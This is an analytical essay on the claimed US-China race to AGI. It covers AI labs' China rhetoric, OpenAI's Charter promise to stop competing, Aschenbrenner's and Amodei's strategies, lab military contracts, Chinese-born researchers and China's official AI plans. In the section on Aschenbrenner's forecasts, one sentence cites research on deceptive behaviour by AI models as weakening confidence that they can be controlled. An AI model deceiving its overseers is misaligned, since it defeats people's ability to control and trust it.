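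Some employees stop believing that their laboratory is the careful one. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned as an Anthropic researcher after three years, alarmed by what he had seen and convinced that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Colleagues who stayed and hold valuable shares have a financial reason to conclude that the work must continue, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason or a belief about China persuaded them.

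Executives have also tied their companies' success to the nation's. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how laboratories' public statements moved in about two years from benefits for all humanity to rivalry between countries. In a 2024 article for the *Washington Post*, Altman presented control of AI's future as a contest between nations and called for heavy investment in infrastructure. Werner notes that his "us" meant both Altman and the United States. Readers who accept this usage will see OpenAI's success as America's. Werner suspects self-interest, because rivalry with China is one of the few causes both parties will spend public money on. But she also finds in the early writings of Altman and Amodei a deep conviction that the winner in AI takes everything.

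It is harder to show that this patriotism motivates ordinary staff. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao Shunyu (2025) gives quite different reasons for joining Anthropic in October 2024. He was a theoretical physicist in a field that had run out of experiments, he thought AI offered more to young people, and he enjoyed seeing his research improve a leading model at once. He is only one person, and he later resigned partly over the company's statements about China, but many of his colleagues may also have come because the work was interesting. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative", in which one laboratory or one system takes humanity into a new era. That story is flattering to engineers even without a foreign enemy.

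Stopping looks irresponsible to anyone who thinks a worse developer would then take the lead. One of the two scenarios in Anthropic's paper describes a 2028 in which America "has chosen not to act" and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Even when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he limited the slowdown to the length of the American lead, in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI. An employee who shares this view can support a short delay but not an open-ended one. Coxon drew a different conclusion and resigned, but Anthropic carried on without him, so he was not responsible for what China did next.

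### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

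OpenAI's Charter mentions no country. In it, OpenAI wrote that its main duty was to humanity and that AGI should benefit everyone. It warned against a race, but also gave itself a reason to stay at the front of one by writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

OpenAI alone would decide whether a competitor shared its values, how close that competitor was and whether it was ahead. The company has never publicly invoked the clause. It could have considered invoking it in May 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI might fairly have replied that "transformative" AI need not meet that definition, that Anthropic was forecasting progress in general, or that OpenAI would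 get there first. Any of these replies would have let it keep competing without breaking its promise.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published some years after the Charter, still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not list it. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but he names no trigger and does not promise to stop competing with anyone. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after he published the new principles, so the company seems to have stopped repeating the promise without withdrawing it.

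OpenAI has made other changes in the same direction. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reports that the company dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the company's 2026 principles put more weight on economic benefits than its Charter did. A company that needed investors would have made these changes even if it had not been thinking about China.

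Altman does not mention China in the 2026 principles either, although OpenAI had invoked it throughout its submission to the Trump administration a year earlier. He made his claim about a Chinese AGI programme in 2017, while OpenAI was still working out the Charter. From early on, the company seems to have told the public and the government different stories, and most of what it has said about a race between nations is not in its statements of principle.

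### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has made the case for racing more fully than any company has. His essay *Situational Awareness* is 165 pages long, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Most of his argument about China is in one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*.

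Aschenbrenner begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks it would probably let the leading country find a rival's submarines and missile launchers and destroy its nuclear deterrent. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

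This conclusion depends heavily on the speed Aschenbrenner assumes. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal rate, so a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress. If AI only tripled the rate, because engineers still had to test weapons and build factories, the same lead would equal six years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Aschenbrenner accepts that many things would cause delays, but he expects robot factories to multiply quickly and thinks the leader would not need godlike inventions.

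Aschenbrenner did not claim that China was already racing. In 2024 he thought its models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Communist Party took AGI seriously. He argued that China could then build more than the United States and steal the algorithms, which American laboratories guarded poorly. Chinese AI chips were two to three times worse for the money, but making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner wrote that he didn't know the party's intentions, but he advised Americans to assume an all-out effort. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot soldiers and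 police would never mutiny.

His claim that a lead makes AI safer is the part of the argument that matters most to people in laboratories. A country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead checking that it could control its systems, but a country two months ahead would not dare to slow down. Someone frightened of AI can therefore work on making American models more powerful and think of it as gaining time for safety.

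Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With AI, a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. He thinks the United States should secure its victory first and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

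That deal is the weakest part of the plan. If superintelligence lets its owner destroy a rival's deterrent, China would be relying on a promise it could not enforce. It would also have a motive to attack before the American lead became decisive. Katzke and Futerman based their case against racing on this danger. Aschenbrenner recognises it too, and expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters. He thinks a long lead would stabilise the situation, but a government that fears permanent defeat may find a long American lead more alarming than a short one.

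According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2024) summary, Aschenbrenner also predicted that the national security agencies would take over, with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks back at the forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to tighten security, but it loosened export controls and approved commercial deals. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour by AI models has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about controlling them.

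### Amodei's plan for democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but he is less hopeful about peace. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal, and that it did not. He concludes that people will have to fight for AI to help democracy.

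Amodei's "current guess" at how to do it is an "entente strategy", which he credits to a RAND draft, according to Transformer. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead, which might be only temporary, to achieve military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the most hostile governments would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

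Amodei relies more on persuasion than Aschenbrenner does, and he wants private companies to cooperate with governments, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the countries that took part later used what they had learned to work on weapons. An autocrat who knew Amodei's aims would also have little reason to accept the offer. Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments, and The Decoder quotes him in January 2026 urging democracies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

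After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls had become even more important, though some people had concluded that they had failed. DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, for much less money, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. But American models were also cheaper than people supposed, and Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions. He argued that costs fall throughout the industry and companies spend the savings on better models, so an efficient DeepSeek would still want as many chips as it could get.

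Amodei then wrote that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get the chips, he argued, both countries would have such systems, creating a "bipolar world". China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to help build better AI. Amodei called export controls "existentially important" because he thought only well-enforced controls could keep the chips from China. He added that he did not see DeepSeek's people "themselves as adversaries", NBC DFW reported.

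*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. A commenter replied that these countries probably still wouldn't have enough computing power to run the models competitively, in which case part of Amodei's argument would hold. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* makes a broader objection. Its writer would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but denies that those are the only choices. Amodei's two futures differ only in who has the chips, and he leaves out a future in which the two governments agree on limits and one in which neither country builds such systems.

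By May 2026 Anthropic was saying it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its paper on 2028, it cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet it put the best American models only "at least several months" ahead, and it attributed the small lead mainly to gaps in the export controls and to distillation. That may be right, since Chinese executives themselves complain about the shortage of chips. But the explanation is hard to test, because Anthropic can take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening.

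In that paper, Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. But it expects an advantage in computing power to compound into a "durable lead", so it rejects the idea of a finish line more clearly than the idea of a lasting winner.

### Military work

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories had a duty to work with the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Thousands of Google employees had taken the opposite view in the spring of 2018, when they signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war. They objected to Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Robert Work, who later served on the NSCAI, had set it up in 2017 as deputy defense secretary.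 About a dozen employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Defence officials cited China to argue for closer cooperation with technology companies. In 2019, according to Transformer, US defence secretary Mark Esper called on the companies to work with the military on AI and warned them about China's ambitions. The laboratories later came to agree with him, and some gave similar reasons.

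OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when The Intercept noticed that the company had removed the phrase. OpenAI kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but said that some national security work, such as cyber defence with DARPA, fitted its mission. That December it agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and the announcement cited an accelerating race between the United States and China.

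Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. This time no staff protest forced the company to reverse the decision. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told Wall Street analysts the same month that "we are at war with China".

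These changes probably had other causes besides fear of China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made military work more respectable, and the Pentagon was offering large contracts. Technology companies had also laid off many thousands of people since 2022, which left the remaining staff in a weaker position to protest than Google's engineers were in 2018.

Anthropic began offering its models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024, a month after Amodei described his entente. According to The Decoder, Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay that democracies could legitimately use AI surveillance and influence against hostile autocracies, but needed new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect their own citizens from the same tools. He found fully autonomous weapons a harder question, because they also have legitimate uses in defending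 democracies.

Within weeks those limits led to an open dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. At the end of February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once and drew heavy criticism, including a boycott campaign called QuitGPT. In *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, The Decoder interprets Altman's April principles partly as an indirect reply to that criticism.

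The dispute shows how the race story can work against a laboratory that believes it. Anthropic had justified its military work by the need to keep democracies ahead of China. But if the nation's survival depends on AI, officials can ask why a private supplier should decide how the armed forces use it. Werner anticipated this in 2024, when she warned laboratories that spoke as if they were the nation. She recalled that the government had told many physicists to get in line or get out of the way during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War.

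Some employees still objected. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. They asked for less than the Maven protesters of 2018, who had wanted Google to stay out of war altogether.

### Chinese-born researchers

American laboratories depend heavily on people born in the country they describe as the rival. In a 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Qian cites research in which Chinese talent made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Neither figure is specific to the large laboratories, and the second leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019. Qian says people stay mostly for practical reasons. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and a shortage of chips gives their researchers less freedom to try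 new ideas.

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that talk of an AI arms race with China is racialised. She writes that people who believe in a "clash of civilisations", in which East and West are separate cultures bound to oppose each other, rule out peaceful alternatives before considering them. She also connects the rhetoric to the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of being overrun by Asians, and to techno-Orientalism, which associates Asia with threatening technology. An essay published by the AI Now Institute applies similar reasoning to the NSCAI's final report. The essay accepts that concern about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression is urgent, but objects that the commission treated conflict between the two civilisations as inevitable and just.

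Earlier technology races give this argument mixed support. Americans became just as alarmed about Soviet missiles and cybernetics, so they don't need an Asian rival to exaggerate a threat. But they also feared Japan in the 1980s, and hostility between political systems can't explain that, because Japan was a democracy and an ally.

Some of the laboratories' own literature fits McInerney's description better than the rest. Aschenbrenner's list of weapons that superintelligence might make possible includes a disease that could kill "anybody but Han Chinese". He offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing wants such a weapon, and the example turns a rivalry between governments into one between ethnic groups. Anthropic is more careful in its 2026 paper, where it directs its criticism at the Communist Party and writes that it respects the Chinese people and the achievements of Chinese AI researchers.

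An accusation of racism can also get in the way of a reasonable question about security. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written to OpenAI's board about poor security, and that the company's human resources staff had then called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, the idea of a race with China was far from official policy inside OpenAI at the time. The risk of espionage was real, and in his essay he mentions a Chinese national whom American prosecutors had charged with stealing chip designs from Google.

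The clearest public case of a researcher leaving a laboratory partly because of the rhetoric is Yao Shunyu, the physicist who joined Anthropic in 2024 and resigned on 19 September 2025. Yao attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He probably meant Anthropic's announcement two weeks earlier that it had stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. He believed most of his colleagues would disagree with the wording, but saw no way to stay.

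Yao attributed the other 60 per cent to reasons he couldn't disclose because they involved internal information, so his resignation is weaker evidence than the headlines might suggest. He also stayed in the American AI industry, joining Google DeepMind on 29 September. Its chief executive had called that February for democracies to lead in AI. Yao evidently could work for a company that wanted to stay ahead of China, so his objection may have been to his employer calling his country an adversary.

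Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) distinguishes the physicist Yao Shunyu from another researcher whose name is spelled the same in English but ends in a different Chinese character. The other Yao Shunyu returned to China and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian lists him among the prominent returnees whom people cite as proof that China is gaining talent. Anyone who confuses the two could easily mistake the physicist's resignation for another loss of talent to China.

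Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to secure their secrets within a year or two. Stricter vetting might well catch some spies, but it would also burden people who make up about a third of the leading AI researchers in the United States. If enough of them left, the country could lose more of its lead than the vetting protected.

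## What China says and does, and how each country reads the other

American executives and officials have made confident claims about what China wants from AI. China's leaders discuss their aims in private, so outsiders have to judge mainly from published plans and speeches, government spending and what Chinese companies do.

### What the official texts set as goals

China's leaders set out their aims for AI in six main texts between 2017 and 2026. Only the last includes AGI among those aims, as a minor one.

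| Text | Main goals | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, become a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Not a target |
| Xi Jinping's address to the Politburo, October 2018 | Lead in AI theory and hold the "commanding heights" of core technologies | Not a target |
| Xi's address to the Politburo, April 2025 | Become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, with an emphasis on applications | Not a target |
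| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Cooperate with other countries on safety, technical standards and access to AI | Not a target |
| AI+ Initiative, August 2025 | Bring AI devices and agents into general use, with take-up above 90 per cent by 2030 | Not mentioned |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Spread AI through the economy between 2026 and 2030 | "Explore development paths" |

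In its 2017 plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage. But the plan's numerical targets are for the size of the core AI industry, which was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030. Officials could meet all of these targets by helping companies sell enough cameras, translation programs and factory robots, without bringing anyone closer to AGI.

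The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, sometimes meets for a group lesson on an important subject. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) treats the session on AI that Xi chaired in October 2018 as a sign of how much the leadership valued the technology. Xi told his colleagues that China should take the "commanding heights" of AI's core technologies. The phrase is a military term for high ground that lets an army control the area below, and Chinese officials apply it to many industries. The Party's Central Committee used it about AI again in October 2025, in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, but this time it referred to AI's industrial applications. Xi evidently sees AI as a field in which countries compete and China must not come second, which is different from believing that the competition ends when somebody builds one particular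 machine.

Of the six texts, the AI+ Initiative gives the most detail on what the government wants done. Transformer notes that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence and resembles the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which aimed to get every industry online. The most urgent purposes of AI+ are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the plan closely matches how the Party imagined AI six years earlier, as a tool for reaching economic, political and social goals within about five years.

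China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, took a similar view in an article in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, comparing AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from electricity by wiring its factories and homes, and it loses little if another country built the first power station. If China's planners believe this comparison, they should care more about how many companies use AI than about which laboratory has the best model.

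AGI had come up before the 2026 plan. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI and to guard against its risks. The following month, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. Three years later, the five-year plan promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any specific approach. But a mention in a five-year plan can help laboratories and local officials justify spending on AGI, even if the plan's drafters were undecided.

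### The Chinese term for AGI

Chinese speakers commonly use the same term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), for both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", which mean different things in English. *Tongyong* describes something with many uses, so a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers medical questions could reasonably count as *tongyong* even if it falls far short of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

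Anyone who translates the five-year plan into English therefore has to choose between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI". If they choose "AGI", the sentence seems to describe the goal that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Congress to race towards, whereas "general-purpose AI" makes it a description of better software for many industries, which fits the rest of the plan. In the commission's 2026 staff paper, Luong made a similar point about Chinese officials' usage.

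Chinese leaders may still have more than the modest meaning in mind, because an official in Beijing who wanted a machine as intelligent as a person would use the same ambiguous words. Some Chinese scientists clearly mean human-level intelligence. Zhu Songchun runs an institute in Beijing devoted to it, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has written and spoken about what it requires. According to Transformer, both think that true AGI must be embodied, meaning that it must act in the physical world, as a robot does. Zhu doubts that training ever-larger language models, the method on which American laboratories have spent most, will produce AGI. A government that listened to these two scientists might want AGI very much and still not try to win the contest that American laboratories describe.

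### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

The best-known case against the idea that the US and China are racing to AGI is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he circulated in May 2025 and published in a book in 2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

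Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that the United States and China compete in AI, as they do in other industries, but denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. He finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. On that question he is closer to Aschenbrenner than to people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, and the two men disagree mainly about China.

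Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that officials don't share an understanding of the stakes. Some people in a government may want to win a race to superintelligence, while others think of AI as a "normal" but strategically important technology. Both groups want to stay ahead, so both may support the same chip restrictions and spending. A foreign government that sees only the policy can't easily tell which belief produced it. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were.

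In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of the government's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and see current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough to reach it. The leadership has not made AGI a national priority. It wants AI to help China move away from an economy based on cheap exports, and there is no sign of large state investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't name the advisers, so readers have to trust their judgement of who is influential and what those people think.

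During 2024 two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, released models that came close to the best Western ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Chinese government then put more effort into adoption and launched AI+. A government racing to AGI would have had good reason to gather chips and money for a much larger model instead, because it had just learned that its laboratories could compete. China was also reforming its economy in ways that suggest less central direction. For example, a law of April 2025 promised private companies stronger protection of their rights.

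### Money and computing power

According to Transformer, a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require China to centralise its computing power, which it has made no concerted move to do. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. China has fewer such chips than the United States, and they are split among its internet companies, smaller laboratories and local governments. If the government thought that AGI would decide the balance of power, it could order these organisations to pool their chips.

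This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race. The US government hasn't pooled American chips either, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are pursuing AGI anyway. Chinese companies could do the same.

The state also directs some of the construction. In 2022 the planning commission launched the East Data West Compute programme, which builds data centres in regions where land and electricity are cheaper, and gave it the same standing as China's national schemes for moving water and electricity across the country. According to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus*, by mid-2024 China had directly invested more than $6.1 billion in the programme's eight computing clusters and attracted more than $28 billion in other funding. The total is about $34 billion, while American companies have been putting hundreds of billions into data centres. The clusters also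 serve ordinary customers and are far apart, so they look more like public infrastructure than a secret project.

Chinese AI companies also invest only a fraction of what Western laboratories do, according to Transformer. Kyle Chan, now a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", by which he means efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He attributes this to the industry's constraints and to government policy.

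Luong's paper left open how much is due to each. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adjusted to the export controls. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and partly compensated with more efficient models and better software. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. A laboratory in that position will spend little on giant training runs even if it badly wants AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the emphasis on adoption also suits what China does have, including a strong industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors.

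Looser export controls could help show which explanation is right. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. If Chinese companies obtain many more chips and use most of them to serve customers, that would support the view that China's leaders and companies put adoption first by choice. A sudden jump in the size of their training runs would suggest that a shortage of chips had been holding them back. Neither result would settle what the government wants, since companies make most of these choices.

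### The evidence that China is racing

The clearest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as the company's primary objective. Alibaba also announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than the state and outside investors had together put into the eight national clusters by mid-2024.

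These statements may partly be marketing, as similar ones in California may be, because ambitious projects appeal to engineers and investors. But if a Chinese company did build AGI, the government would have ways to get hold of it, even if AGI had never been a national goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly allows for a Chinese company building AGI when he describes the real race as one between "predominantly US-headquartered companies".

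*The three main doctrines* reports that the Chinese government announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. The announcement it cites came from the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which promised to finance companies throughout the AI industry over five years. Much of this will be lending, and a bank that expects to be repaid will tend to favour companies with customers. The sum shows that the state wants a big AI industry, but it is little evidence of whether the state is pursuing AGI.

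Chinese authorities have warned leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to news reports cited in *The three main doctrines*, they feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American officials might detain them to use as bargaining chips. The second fear has a precedent, since Canada arrested a senior Huawei executive in 2018 at the request of the United States. The warning shows that officials consider these people and their knowledge strategically important. But they might give experts in chips or batteries the same warning, so it doesn't show what they think AI will become.

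According to Rendall and colleagues, neither country is using as much secrecy or control over technology as in the nuclear arms race. The warning about travel is a step in that direction, but most Chinese AI companies give their best models away, which would have been unthinkable for a weapons laboratory. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, quotes the bank JPMorgan on models that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in the summer of 2026. The models came close to the best American ones, and anyone could download them. If the Chinese government believed these models would soon decide who ruled the world, it would surely have stopped the companies from giving them away. It may still do so, because giving a model away helps a company that is behind win users, and that benefit shrinks if the company takes the lead.

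The hardest objection to answer is that China's leaders may not publish what they really intend. The Politburo releases summaries of its study sessions, not transcripts. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". China has hidden a strategic programme before. Mao Zedong called the atom bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 and kept belittling it in public after deciding in 1955 to build one.

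A Chinese AGI project would be hard to hide because it would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-led AGI project have its own intelligence division, which could monitor the energy that Chinese data centres draw from the grid, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The paper also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before, much as the CIA did with Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s.

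Some analysts treat the race as a fact. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* goes further and refers to China's "pursuit of AGI supremacy". But it argues that the contest is increasingly about control of AI infrastructure, and its main example is Huawei's progress in making advanced chips. China wants those chips for many reasons, including independence from American suppliers, so Huawei's progress is poor evidence of a plan to reach AGI first.

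An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, falls between the two sides. Its author sees Chinese laboratories "doggedly in pursuit" of the Americans and expects them to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence. He sees no finish line in the race because he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His view fits the public evidence better than either extreme. Several Chinese companies want AGI, and the government wants a strong AI industry that doesn't depend on the United States. No good public evidence shows that the government is running a crash programme to get AGI first, but nobody can rule out that it will start one.

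### How one side's text becomes the other's evidence

Speaking to Russian students about AI on 1 September 2017, six weeks after China published its AI plan, Vladimir Putin said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge with the rest of the world if it took the lead, but people rarely quote that part. Although Russia has never been close to leading in AI, people still quote the line about ruling the world because it expresses the whole idea of a race in a few words.

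In *AGI*, a talk about racing and cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) showed a slide that set Putin's sentence about ruling the world beside one from the State Council's 2017 plan about seizing a strategic opportunity "to build China’s first-mover advantage". Read together, the two sentences can make China seem to share Putin's ambition, although the State Council was writing mostly about industry. The next slides gave a more complicated picture, dividing the "race" into several competitions, for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses.

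American companies simplified China's 2017 AI plan further. The State Council wrote it largely to tell ministries and provincial governments what to work on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That description has some basis, since a country that wants to be a world centre of AI presumably hopes to catch up with the leader. But it presents the plan's targets for Chinese industry as an enemy's deadline for overtaking the United States.

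Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American researchers at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that they feared might misuse AI or reach AGI first and gain what Triolo calls "unspecified advantages". This fear therefore came mainly from American ideas about AGI, before there was much Chinese material on the subject to interpret. People who already held it could then find support for it in China's 2017 plan, which had been public for years.

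In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American programme to reach AGI before China. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the commission's report offered no substantive evidence of such a race. He also found several technical errors in the report and compared its claim to the missile gap.

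In a comment under the name garrison, Lovely also wrote that the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing was itself "pretty convincing evidence" that it was not. He is partly right, because the commission exists to study China and had every reason to include such evidence if it had any. But the failure is informative only if the search was thorough, and the report's technical errors about AI suggest it may not have been. American analysts in the 1950s did the opposite with Soviet missiles, treating the lack of evidence as no reason to lower their estimates. Lovely's inference is better here, but it would be safer to say that the claim that China is racing remains unsupported.

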